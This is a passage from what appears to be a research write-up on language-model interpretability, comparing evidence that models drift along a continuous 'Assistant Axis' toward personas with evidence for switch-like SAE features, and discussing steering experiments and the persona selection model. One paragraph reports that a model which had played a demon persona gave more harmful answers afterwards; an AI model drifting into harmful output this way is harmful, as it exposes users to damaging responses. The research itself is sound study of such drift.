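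A second experiment used much weaker steering and measured how far the activations moved along an axis from the assistant to the personas. It tested 11 narrative features that had brought back assistant-like speech when weakened. Strengthening them moved the model towards the personas, and weakening them moved it towards the assistant. At each feature's best layer, the effect was larger than the feature's angle to the axis predicted. The excess ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the effects of random SAE features. The lower figure is weak evidence, since about one random feature in six would exceed it at any given layer. Four assistant features should have done the reverse, but only two moved the model towards the assistant. One moved it towards the personas, and the fourth gave irregular results.

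### A continuous axis or separate sets of features?

Lu and colleagues describe a continuous axis, while Danilov and colleagues describe sets of features, some of which behave like switches. Both descriptions can be true, because a reply's position on an axis is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose one switch moves a reply one unit away from the assistant. If it is on in 45 percent of Jane's replies and all of Poppy's, their average positions are 0.45 and 1. Jane appears to be almost halfway between the assistant and Poppy, although each of her replies is at either 0 or 1.

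Averaging could make the Assistant Axis look smoother than it is, because each role's vector combines many answers and the main drift curves combine up to 100 conversations. Plotting single replies would test this, since they would form two groups if the change is mostly a switch. Lu and colleagues already provide some evidence for gradual change, as they also show single conversations in which the model moves away from the assistant slowly over many turns. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) likewise describes a difference of degree, finding that characters often slip back into the assistant's manner when the requested personality is present but too weak to overcome the default.

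The assistant's extreme position on the axis is also compatible with a shared core, because centring removes everything the roles have in common. The personas could share most of the assistant's features and still be far from it on the map.

Separate features can also show differences that do not appear on the axis. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but a model that had played the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards. A list of features might distinguish the two personas.

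The small overlap between the assistant and stories seems harder to reconcile with *The Persona Selection Model*, in which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the assistant is roughly like a character in a story the model generates. But many of the story features come from tokens before the story starts, when the model is preparing to narrate. If the assistant is a character, it is presumably the narrator of any story a user requests, and the people in that story needn't resemble it. A fairer test would present the same conversation once as a chat and once as dialogue in a novel, then compare the features on the helper's words. The results from steering base models fit Marks and colleagues' view better, since steering along the Assistant Axis led to therapists and consultants even in models without assistant training.
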